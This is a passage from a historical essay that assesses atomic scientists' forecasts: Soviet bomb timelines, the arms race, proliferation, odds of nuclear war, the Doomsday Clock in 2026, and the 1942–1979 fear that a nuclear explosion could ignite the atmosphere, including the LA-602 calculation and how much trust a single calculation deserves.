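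The estimates also did not change as time passed. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, and by then some meant a first test while others may have meant a reactor or a stockpile. The CIA repeated its mid-1953 date in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* points out that the agency's analysts gave the same date again in September. The bomb had already gone off by then, and Truman announced the test three days later.

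The alarmed scientists did not exaggerate on this question. An official who thought Szilard excitable and added a few years to his estimate would have made it less accurate.

### The arms race

In 1949 the scientists advising on the hydrogen bomb gave it a better than even chance of being built within five years, and the United States exploded its first such device three years later. A bomb tested at Bikini in March 1954 released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT, 750 times as much as the 20,000-ton bomb the Franck group had described. The Bikini bomb was far more powerful than its designers had expected. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone, making the crew ill and killing one of them. Teller's side of the dispute had also been right that Stalin would not wait for America. Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman made his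 decision, and they tested versions of it in 1953 and 1955.

The Franck group predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin "in earnest not later than the morning after" the first demonstration. Stalin ordered his all-out programme two weeks after Hiroshima, about when the group had expected. The American build-up began slowly, with only about 50 bombs in 1948. By 1986 the world had about 70,300 warheads, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Its updated count for the start of 2026 is 12,187, of which Russia and the United States own about 86%. Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, calls the Franck Report prescient, which is fair for its prediction of a race. However, the group was wrong to think a rival could draw level in eight to ten years. The Soviet stockpile did not pass the American one until the late 1970s.

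It also predicted that the race would make surprise attack tempting, because retaliation would have to come by aircraft. From 1960 the United States, and later the Soviet Union, deployed missiles on submarines that an enemy could not reliably find, which made it much harder to gain anything by striking first.

In November 1946 Einstein and eight colleagues, calling themselves the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, set out to raise a million dollars to teach the public six "statements of fact". Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) printed them in full. The first was that atomic bombs could now be made cheaply and in large numbers and would become more destructive. The bombs indisputably became more numerous and more destructive, but "cheaply" is harder to defend, since the political scientist John Mueller, in the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons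 Don't Matter*, puts the cost of America's Cold War arsenal at $5–10 trillion. The second statement, that there was no military defence and none should be expected, has held up well for any large attack.

### How many countries would have the bomb

The committee's third statement was that other nations could rediscover the secret processes by themselves. They could, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. In 1946 Bethe and Seitz had discussed six candidates: Russia, France, China, Argentina (perhaps with its neighbours), Sweden and Switzerland. The first three built bombs. Sweden and Switzerland seriously considered building them but gave up.

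Forecasts of how many countries would build nuclear weapons were far too high. Mueller recalls that John F. Kennedy, while running for president in 1960, thought there might be 10, 15 or 20 nuclear-capable countries by the 1964 election. When that election took place in November, there were five, including China, which had joined the month before. C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist, expected 12 countries to be able to make fissionable material by 1965, according to Goldstein and Miller in *Accidental War*. Snow's forecast was less extreme than it sounds, because a country can have the reactors and chemical plants for making plutonium without wanting a bomb.

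Mueller thinks most countries held back because nuclear weapons are expensive, hard to make and provocative to own. Others give more credit to American promises of protection and to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries agreed not to acquire the bomb. Fear of a world with twenty nuclear powers was a large part of why the American and Soviet governments wanted that treaty, so the forecasts may have helped to prevent what they predicted. This is another example of the prevention paradox, and a reason not to count Kennedy's figure as simply a false alarm. But the treaty can't explain why his date was wrong, because it came four years after the election by which he had expected at least ten nuclear powers.

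### World government or ruin

Many of the scientists first warned that the bomb was dangerous, then argued that only one kind of politics could contain it. Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War* recounts that in January 1946 Einstein called preventing war "a virtual impossibility" while sovereign states kept their own armaments, and said that only a world government could bring peace. The Emergency Committee's last two statements similarly held that if war broke out, countries would use atomic bombs, which would "surely destroy our civilization", and that there was no solution except international control and, ultimately, an end to war.

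The United States fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, with the Soviet Union backing the other side, and neither used an atomic bomb. Nuclear powers later fought long wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan without using one, and India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed by then, fought in Kashmir in 1999 without using one either. The committee was wrong if it meant any war involving a nuclear power. It may have meant all-out war between the superpowers, which hasn't happened, so that claim and the further one about civilisation remain untested. The severity was at least plausible. Russell cites a Pentagon estimate from 1958 that such a war would kill 160 million Americans, 200 million people in the Soviet Union and everyone in Britain and Western Europe.

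Russell made two forecasts that can be checked. In November 1945 he told the House of Lords that there would probably be no great war within ten years, and there was none on the scale he had in mind. In 1951 he wrote that, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen by the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. None of the three had happened by 2000.

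Russell and Einstein's committee overlooked the fairly ordinary possibility that rival states might keep their bombs, threaten each other for decades, sign limited treaties and avoid using the weapons, without ever settling who should govern the world. The committee stated as fact its view that this could not last, in the same list as claims about bomb production that its members were qualified to make.

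The boldest forecasts with dates came mostly from people who had not built the bomb. In 1960 Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war. Mueller collected these examples to show how wrong people had been, so they don't show how common such confidence was, but they are still bad forecasts. The explosions Snow predicted did not happen. If by "certainty" he meant 99%, that outcome was 90 times as likely under a forecast of 10% as under his.

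### The arithmetic of survival

Seventy-seven years have passed since two hostile powers first had the bomb. If the risk of nuclear war was the same in each of those years, the chance of avoiding it for the whole period was the chance of avoiding it in one year, raised to the 77th power. That is about 46% for a yearly risk of 1%, about 2% for a risk of 5%, and about 0.03%, or one in 3,300, for a risk of 10%.

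The record is therefore very strong evidence against a steady risk of 10% a year, and fairly strong evidence against 5%. Snow's forecast, read as 99% within ten years, implies about 37% a year, which is out of the question as a long-run rate. But the record is almost no help in choosing between lower figures. A yearly risk of 0.1% would give a 93% chance of 77 years without nuclear war, only about twice the chance at 1%. Yet over the next century, 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of nuclear war, and 0.1% to about 10%.

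The risk has surely not been constant, either. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and even. If they were one in three, and the risk in every other year was close to zero, the world had about a 67% chance of getting through all 77 years, which is better than its chance under a steady 1% a year. Someone who warned in 1961 of a serious danger of war in the next few years could have been right about the odds. An average over the Cold War is also a poor guide to 2027, which will have different leaders, weapons and rivalries.

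### Near misses

Near misses offer some evidence about the risk of nuclear war that survival alone does not. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface near Cuba, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the exhausted captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down. Accounts conflict on how close the captain came to using it.

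In November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had mistakenly fed training data into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites and found nothing. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five, and reported it as a false alarm. In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin.

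For any of the three false warnings to start a war, several more people would have had to believe it, and a leader would have had to order a launch. Nobody knows how likely that was, so we can't assume that each episode carried an even chance of war. The submarine incident is more worrying, because the officers on board may have been able to fire the torpedo without a signal from Moscow. The episodes suggest that the risk of war was not negligible, at least in 1962, but they don't show that Snow and Morgenthau were right to call war nearly certain.

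### Recent estimates of the risk

Researchers now ask for explicit probabilities. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* describes a survey of nuclear experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting geopolitical events. The median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045 was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The survey used two questionnaires a month apart, and the median participant spent nine hours on them in total. A total of 110 experts and 41 superforecasters completed the first.

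A 5% risk spread evenly over about 20 years is roughly one chance in 400 each year, and a 1% risk is one in 2,000. If those had been the yearly risks since 1949, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe until now would have been 82% using the experts' figure and 96% using the superforecasters'. Both chances are high, so the absence of a catastrophe is little reason to believe one group over the other. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions with answers a year or so away, and nobody has shown that this skill extends to questions 20 years away. The experts know far more about the weapons, but people who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to make a career of studying it.

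A disagreement this large can indicate how uncertain the forecasts are. A pilot study in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) set out to measure how far skilled forecasters and subject experts disagree about nuclear use and escalation for this reason. Forecasters can also be asked questions that can be checked sooner. In a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute included questions on whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 or by 2030. None had by 2024, but that outcome fits a forecast of 1% about as well as one of 5%.

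The participants in the Belfer Center survey also compared remedies, and most favoured a system for several countries to communicate in a crisis. This is far more modest than the international ownership of uranium mines that the scientists wanted in 1946.

### Why there was no war

How well the scientists' alarm holds up depends partly on why the war they feared never came. Winston Churchill suggested one reason in 1955, when he predicted that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror", meaning that leaders would avoid a war that would destroy their own countries. If he was right, the scientists understood what the weapons could do but misjudged how leaders would respond. The Franck group, for example, had thought retaliation would be a weak deterrent.

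Mueller argues that even deterrence gets too much credit. He says the great powers had already learned from the Second World War to avoid another, and that the Soviet Union never seriously considered attacking Western Europe. He cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who studied the Warsaw Pact's war plans and found that in all of them the planners assumed NATO would start the war. On this view, there was never much danger of a war for the bomb to prevent, and the scientists' alarm was largely unfounded.

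That answers the fear of a planned Soviet invasion well, but the fear of accidents less well. Leaders who badly want peace may still launch if they believe missiles are already on the way. The Cuban crisis also began when the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles on the island, so it is odd to treat the weapons as irrelevant to the most dangerous moment of the Cold War.

Nuclear powers held back even against enemies without the bomb, which fear of retaliation and memories of the world war cannot easily explain. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons. Some military planners saw few useful targets, and some leaders worried about how allies or other nuclear powers would react. But many scholars also see a taboo, a shared sense that using the bomb would be monstrous. The scientists helped to create it with their essays and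 lectures after 1945. Some of them later campaigned against fallout, and from 1957 Rotblat and others brought Soviet and Western scientists together at the Pugwash conferences to discuss arms control. To the extent that the taboo prevented nuclear war, the scientists achieved some of what they hoped for by raising the alarm, though in a different way from the one they recommended.

Treaties probably did less to shrink the arsenals than their admirers suppose. Kristensen and colleagues note that officials often credit arms control agreements for the fall in warheads, although the vast majority of it came in the 1990s, just after the Cold War ended. The treaties of the 1960s and 1970s limited testing and some kinds of missile, but the stockpiles kept growing. The main benefit of those treaties may have been to get the two sides used to talking and to make each less afraid of surprise.

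Luck also played a part, unless the submarine captain off Cuba could never have fired. Luck is compatible with all the other explanations. Deterrence and the taboo may have kept the risk low in most years, while in a few dangerous weeks much depended on who happened to be on duty. If so, the scientists were right to warn of serious danger, though the forecasts of certain war were wrong.

### Arms control and the Doomsday Clock in 2026

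New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The two countries had stopped exchanging data under it in 2023. The Washington Times (2026) described in June how each could now deploy more weapons. Russia could do so mainly by fitting more warheads to modernised missiles, and the United States by loading more onto existing launchers or reactivating empty ones.

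The world total is still falling only because the two countries are dismantling warheads they retired long ago. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, expects that new warheads will soon enter stockpiles faster than old ones are dismantled. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), and stood at about 9,745 at the start of 2026. Kristensen and colleagues think that China, India, North Korea, Pakistan, Britain and possibly Russia are adding to their stockpiles. They estimate that about 2,100 warheads are on high alert.

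The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published a Doomsday Clock since 1947. The closer the hands are to midnight, the closer its board thinks the world is to catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 the board moved them from 89 seconds to midnight to 85, the closest they have ever been, as the *Bulletin* announced in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). After the Cold War they stood at 17 minutes, according to the Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026).

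The clock should not be read as a forecast, because it has no defined event, no deadline and no rule for turning seconds into odds. The setting has gone from 17 minutes to 85 seconds, a twelfth as long, but the board does not claim that catastrophe has become 12 times as likely. The clock's scope has also grown. *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (UChicago News, 2026) lists climate change, AI and disinformation among the reasons for the latest move, along with expiring nuclear treaties, so a change in the setting need not reflect a change in the danger of nuclear war.

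Each setting is a group's judgement of whether things are getting better or worse, made public partly to prompt action. Even if the judgement is good, nobody can check it against events as they can Szilard's forecast of six years. The hands stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis, which ended before the board could respond. In 1963, after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, the *Bulletin* moved the hands back to twelve minutes to midnight.

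## The fear of igniting the atmosphere, 1942 to 1979

In the summer of 1942, three years before anyone exploded an atomic bomb, atomic scientists began to fear that one might ignite the atmosphere. Whether it would depended only on physics, whereas most of their other forecasts depended on what governments would do.

### Teller's question

Oppenheimer had gathered a small group of theorists at the University of California, Berkeley, to study how a bomb would work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) puts the meeting in July and lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. Fermi had suggested the year before that a fission bomb might be hot enough to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose nuclei fuse fairly easily. Teller had taken up this idea for a hydrogen bomb, and the group spent part of the summer on it.

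Teller asked what a bomb that could ignite deuterium would do to the air. Nearly four-fifths of air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. Bethe told the story in 1991 to the science journalist John Horgan, who later published the transcript (Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Oppenheimer called igniting the air a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". A nitrogen nucleus carries seven positive charges, so two of them repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance. Bethe recalled that Teller was soon convinced.

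Oppenheimer took the train east and met Compton at a holiday house on a lake in Michigan. Compton was the leading expert on how light scatters off electrons, which proved relevant to the question. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) report in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that, by Compton's later account, he and Oppenheimer decided they needed experiments to be sure the air would not burn. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Bethe's estimate rested on theory. Work on the bomb continued in the meantime.

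According to Nautilus, Bethe said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and would not have bothered to go to Michigan. But by then he had known the answer for forty years, so Oppenheimer's trip there is better evidence of how the question looked in 1942 to a very good physicist who didn't yet know the answer.

German leaders heard a cruder version of the same fear. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be certain of controlling a fission reaction once it started, and did not get a definite answer. Speer wrote in his memoirs that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the Earth becoming a glowing star. A fission reaction could not have spread through the Earth, because ordinary rock contains far too little uranium-235. The worry seems to have had little to do with Germany's failure to build a bomb.

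### Three in a million

The public heard about this in 1959, when *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, published the novelist Pearl Buck's account of a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the main passages. Compton told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in one million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower.

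In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976, Bethe wrote that there had never been any such probability and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In 1991 he added that Compton had gone on worrying because he had never seen Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's better one.

Bethe was probably right about the number. The surviving calculation compares how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it, which cannot produce a probability such as three in a million. The interview is also open to doubt because, as Nautilus points out, many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Compton may have offered the figure as a loose way of saying how sure he wanted to be, or Buck may have misunderstood something Compton said about the calculations. Later writers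 have added errors. Horgan, for example, gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times as strict.

But probability did have a place in the decision, because the physicists' knowledge of the laws of physics was incomplete and someone had to decide how much doubt was acceptable. Bethe was correct only in the sense that those laws either allow air to burn or they do not. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting the generations that would never be born. Whoever came up with the limit, it was a fairly demanding standard for a wartime weapon, but it was not obvious that a few physicists should set it for everyone.

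### What the physicists knew before the first test

The best-known calculation is a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the first test of an atomic bomb (Trinity, 16 July 1945). It therefore can't be the work that cleared the way for the test, although popular accounts often treat it that way.

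Little of the earlier work is available. Bethe made his estimate in 1942, and he remembered Konopinski writing "one or two very good papers" at Los Alamos. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943, though it is unclear how closely it resembled LA-602. David Hawkins, the project's official historian at Los Alamos, wrote in 1947 that the wartime work had found that air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, "by a reasonable factor", however hot it became. LA-602 has the same main finding, so the wartime reasoning was probably similar.

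In a letter to Fermi in October 1945, Teller wrote that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He thought the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions then had involved longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time and had a motive for making Trinity look riskier by comparison. But he was also the person who had raised the question of ignition, and three months after the test he did not describe the earlier risk as zero.

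By July 1945 the fear had become a joke at Los Alamos. Fermi offered to take bets on whether the test would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe worried only that the device he had helped design to supply the bomb's first neutrons might not work. James Conant, who helped oversee the project from Washington, had heard the jokes a few minutes before the explosion. When the white light lasted longer than he expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire.

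### The calculation in LA-602

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the rate at which heated air would lose energy with the rate at which fusion would supply it. They called the rate of loss divided by the rate of supply the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. They were unsure of much of the physics, so they deliberately overestimated the danger wherever there was doubt.

They first considered which nuclei in the air could serve as fuel. Nitrogen was the main concern, because the nuclei of oxygen, carbon and the rare gases are more stable and would release comparatively little energy. They assumed that fusing two nitrogen nuclei always produced a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus, and released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). For comparison, a uranium nucleus releases about 200 MeV when it splits. Of the other possible outcomes, one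 would release more energy than the one they assumed, but it is rare, and much of its energy would leave as gamma rays, which would not help to heat the air.

The authors next had to estimate how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists express this as a cross-section, the size of the target that one nucleus effectively presents to another. They measure it in barns, each a millionth of a billionth of a billionth of a square centimetre. Having no measurements, the authors used the physical size of the colliding nuclei, about 2 barns, and assumed that every hit led to fusion. They deliberately overestimated, since nuclei often bounce off each other or break up in less productive ways.

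At low speeds, the electrical repulsion between the nuclei stops most of them from touching. They need about 8.5 MeV to overcome it outright. Below that, they can occasionally get through by quantum tunnelling, but the chance falls steeply as the energy drops. One version of the calculation included tunnelling, and another, even more pessimistic, kept the cross-section at 2 barns however slowly the nuclei moved.

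These assumptions give the rate at which fusion would supply energy. Physicists also quote very high temperatures in electronvolts, and 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees. At that temperature, two nitrogen nuclei typically approach each other at about a sixteenth of the speed of light. In air of ordinary density, each nucleus would fuse about once every seven microseconds. Each fusion releases 17.7 MeV from two nuclei, so fusion would supply about 1.3 MeV per microsecond for each nucleus.

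Hot air also loses energy. At these temperatures the electrons have separated from their atoms, and the fast nuclei collide with them and pass on some of their energy. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays called bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air is largely transparent to these X-rays, so they escape and carry the energy away. To find the rate of loss, the paper calculates how hot the electrons would have to be to radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supplied it.

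At every temperature, the calculated energy losses were greater than the gains from fusion. In cooler air they were thousands of times greater, but the gap narrowed as the air got hotter. Just above 10 MeV, the safety factor (the ratio of losses to gains) fell to about 1.6, with each nucleus gaining about 1.3 MeV per microsecond and losing a little over 2. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls this the only disquieting feature of the results. The margin would have disappeared if the real fusion rate had been 60% higher than the deliberately exaggerated rate used in the calculation, or if the real losses had been 40% lower than calculated.

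They looked for other reactions that might use it up. A bomb at sea could raise clouds of steam, which contain hydrogen, and hydrogen nuclei can also react with nitrogen. The products of one fusion might also hit fresh nitrogen and release more energy. Both effects would probably have been small. Experimenters had already measured how often neutrons and alpha particles react with nitrogen at some of the relevant energies, and the cross-section peaked at only about an eighth of a barn.

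### Why no bomb could heat enough air

Fusion can spread through the air only if the heated region is large enough. The alpha particles from fusion have to stop inside that region, or they carry their energy out. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimated that they would travel about 57 metres on average, so a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air with at least that radius.

Such a sphere contains around 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons. Heating it to 10 MeV would take all the energy from splitting every nucleus in about 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium. The Trinity bomb split about one kilogram. The authors thought at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air in this way, since most of it would leave as radiation. On that estimate, Trinity fell short by a factor of about 150 million.

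But the shortfall depends on what the nitrogen turns into. If it turned into carbon and oxygen, as Bethe remembered Teller originally suggesting, the products would be heavier and more strongly charged than alpha particles and would stop much sooner. The sphere would then need a radius of only about 7 metres and would have less than a five-hundredth of the volume. Heating it would take roughly 50 megatons (the energy of 50 million tons of TNT), about the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. No bomb could put all its energy into heating the sphere, and because this reaction releases only about 10.5 MeV, the safety factor would be well above 2 instead of 1.6. Still, for very large hydrogen bombs, the energy shortfall alone is less reassuring than the Trinity figure suggests.

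Another argument in the paper applied to bombs of any size. In a large enough mass of hot air, X-rays would hit fast-moving electrons before they could escape, and would take energy from them. This is a form of Compton scattering, which Compton discovered in 1922, though usually the light loses energy to the electron. The electrons would then draw more heat from the nuclei. This loss would increase as the burning region grew, so even a reaction that had somehow started would go out within a few hundred metres.

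Radiation does not always escape from the heated air, since a real fireball is opaque for a while, as Wiescher and Langanke note of Trinity's. Konopinski and colleagues briefly addressed the case where the air traps the X-rays completely. Fusion still could not keep the air hot enough, because space filled with trapped radiation can hold an enormous amount of energy at a given temperature. If all the nitrogen in a cubic metre of air fused at once and the energy became trapped radiation, the temperature would settle at around 17 million degrees. That is slightly hotter than the centre of the Sun, but nearly 7,000 times cooler than 10 MeV, and nitrogen hardly fuses at all at such temperatures. This argument barely depends on the cross-section, the most uncertain number in the report.

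The 1946 report concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and even less likely that it would spread without limit. It allows for a distant chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going. The report adds that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might be a worldwide catastrophe, because of the shock through the ground and the radioactive contamination. The argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support, which, according to the report, "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". Bethe later said that ignition was simply impossible, a much firmer claim than his colleagues had made in 1946.

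### Later checks

Some of the further work concerned water. In July 1946 the United States was due to explode an atomic bomb under the surface of Bikini lagoon. That March, Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist famous for his high-pressure experiments, wrote to Bethe to ask whether such a bomb might ignite the sea. Bridgman was an outsider to the field and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He argued that even the best minds lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen in conditions so new. He worried more that the public might turn against science altogether if it learned that scientists had taken such a risk on flimsy evidence.

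Bridgman's letter reached General Groves, but it is unclear whether it changed anything. Bethe published an article that month in the *Bulletin* on whether air or water could explode. The underwater test went ahead on 25 July, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller finished their report about three weeks later. The letter may have prompted the report, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

In the 1950s, the United States was planning hydrogen bombs of many megatons, and some scientists wanted a measured fusion cross-section instead of an assumed one. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to fire nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen, and oxygen at oxygen. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the managers did not tell Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, why anyone wanted them. The team found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed.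 Later measurements suggest that the cross-section probably never exceeds 1 barn, half the assumed value. This would at least double the smallest safety factor, from 1.6 to more than 3.

The tests were evidence too. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya without igniting the atmosphere. Physicists had also learned how hard it is to start fusion on purpose. Bethe recalled that in 1942 the Berkeley group had thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium. This proved very difficult, even though deuterium is a far better fusion fuel than air.

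The fear came back in 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin*. He repeated the three-in-a-million figure from Buck and wanted someone to redo the calculations on a modern computer. Bethe's denial was a reply to this article. Bethe agreed with Dudley that there must never be a nuclear war, but thought there were already many good reasons to prevent one and saw no need to add a false one.

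Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, was ruder. In a classified letter that Inside Science quotes, he declined to clear up "Professor Dudley's confusion" on several points of physics, and said extremely conservative calculations had shown that a runaway reaction was completely impossible in either the air or the sea. Dudley conceded some points and raised new ones, including ordinary hydrogen in the oceans. The *Bulletin*'s editor joked that another round of letters might start a chain reaction he could not contain, and closed the exchange by noting that ordinary hydrogen needs conditions like those inside the Sun to fuse.

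Dudley got something like the recalculation he wanted in 1979, when two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear explosion "under any circumstances". They also asked what would have to be different for one to spread. In the real oceans, about one hydrogen atom in 6,000 is deuterium. If the proportion were 20 times higher, about one in 300, an explosion of 20 million megatons could ignite the sea. Konopinski and colleagues had shown that the losses exceeded the gains, but Weaver and Wood's result is more useful for judging the margin because it gives an idea of how different conditions would have to be.

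| Explosion or requirement | Energy in megatons of TNT |
|---|---|
| Trinity test, 1945 | 0.02 |
| Largest bomb ever exploded, 1961 | 50 |
| Heating the 57-metre sphere of air to 10 MeV, with no waste | About 29,000 |
| The same, if 1% of a fission bomb's energy heats the air | About 2.9 million |
| Igniting an ocean with 20 times the real share of deuterium | 20 million |

### How far to trust a calculation

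The fear of 1942 was a false alarm, because the hazard did not exist. It took little effort to resolve, since Teller put it to colleagues as a question they could answer. It is harder to say whether they had good enough grounds to go ahead with the test in July 1945. Their argument turned out to be right, but they could not have been certain of that at the time, and a mistake could have ended life on Earth.

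Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a simple way to think about the problem. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, what they have really found is the chance if their argument is sound. The argument might contain a mistake. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound. The probability of disaster is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

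where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The first half of the sum covers the case in which the experts are right, and the second covers the case in which they have made a serious mistake.

Suppose the experts put the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens anyway is just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is one in a million. The total is about 1,000 times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that their argument is flawed. If they had put the risk at 10%, the same correction would hardly have mattered.

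If a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, a mistake in it could mean that the true risk is much higher but hardly any lower, because the estimate is already close to zero. In most other calculations, a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

Scientific arguments probably fail at least one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, though physics may be more reliable than medicine. Hospital staff miscalculate doses about 1–2% of the time, even though the sums are simple and lives depend on them.

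A calculation can go wrong in three ways. The underlying theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew that radioactivity helps to keep it warm. The theory may be right but the model may leave out something important. Or the arithmetic may contain a mistake. For ignition, the theory was fairly safe, since physicists understood electrical repulsion and X-ray emission well by 1945. The model was the weakest part, and Konopinski and colleagues nearly said as much when they conceded that a more complicated kind of burning was possible.

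The formula also shows what Compton's supposed limit would have required. Suppose a careful outsider in July 1945 thought the argument showed ignition to be impossible, but put the chance of a serious flaw in it at 1%. To keep the total risk below three in a million, the chance of ignition given a flaw would have had to be below 3 in 10,000. It may well have been, because most conceivable flaws would still have left a bomb the size of Trinity with far too little energy to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody could have calculated that chance, so nobody could have shown that the limit had been met in the way Buck described.

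### The Castle Bravo surprise

Weapons scientists did make a large mistake nine years later. The Castle Bravo test at Bikini in March 1954, whose fallout reached the Japanese fishing boat, yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had expected 4–8 megatons, according to Ord and colleagues.

For decades, the usual explanation was that the bomb's designers had overlooked a reaction. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. Neutrons were meant to turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers supposedly treated the other form, lithium-7, as inert, although fast neutrons can make tritium from it too. If so, the parallel with 1942 would be close, because an overlooked reaction could also have made the ignition calculation wrong. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives this account and argues that when the fate of the world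 depends on a calculation, the chance of a major error should be below 1%. He doubts that the wartime physicists met that standard, since their successors later made such an error in a calculation they had worked on for much longer.

The lithium story is wrong, however. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern calculations at Los Alamos show lithium-7 adding little to the yield. Colleagues at Livermore got similar results using separate computer codes. The story was easy to believe because estimates of how readily fast neutrons make tritium from lithium-7 rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the real fault was elsewhere in the original calculations, perhaps in the figures for how materials behave under extreme pressure, but they think nobody may ever know.

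Ord's conclusion still holds in a weaker form. Expert physicists misjudged a very dangerous experiment by a factor of two or more, and two weapons laboratories still cannot explain why seventy years later, which is hardly comforting. But Castle Bravo is no longer evidence that they missed an important nuclear reaction. An error of a factor of two would have been enough to eliminate the smallest safety factor in LA-602, but Trinity would still have heated millions of times too little air to ignite the atmosphere.

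### Several arguments instead of one

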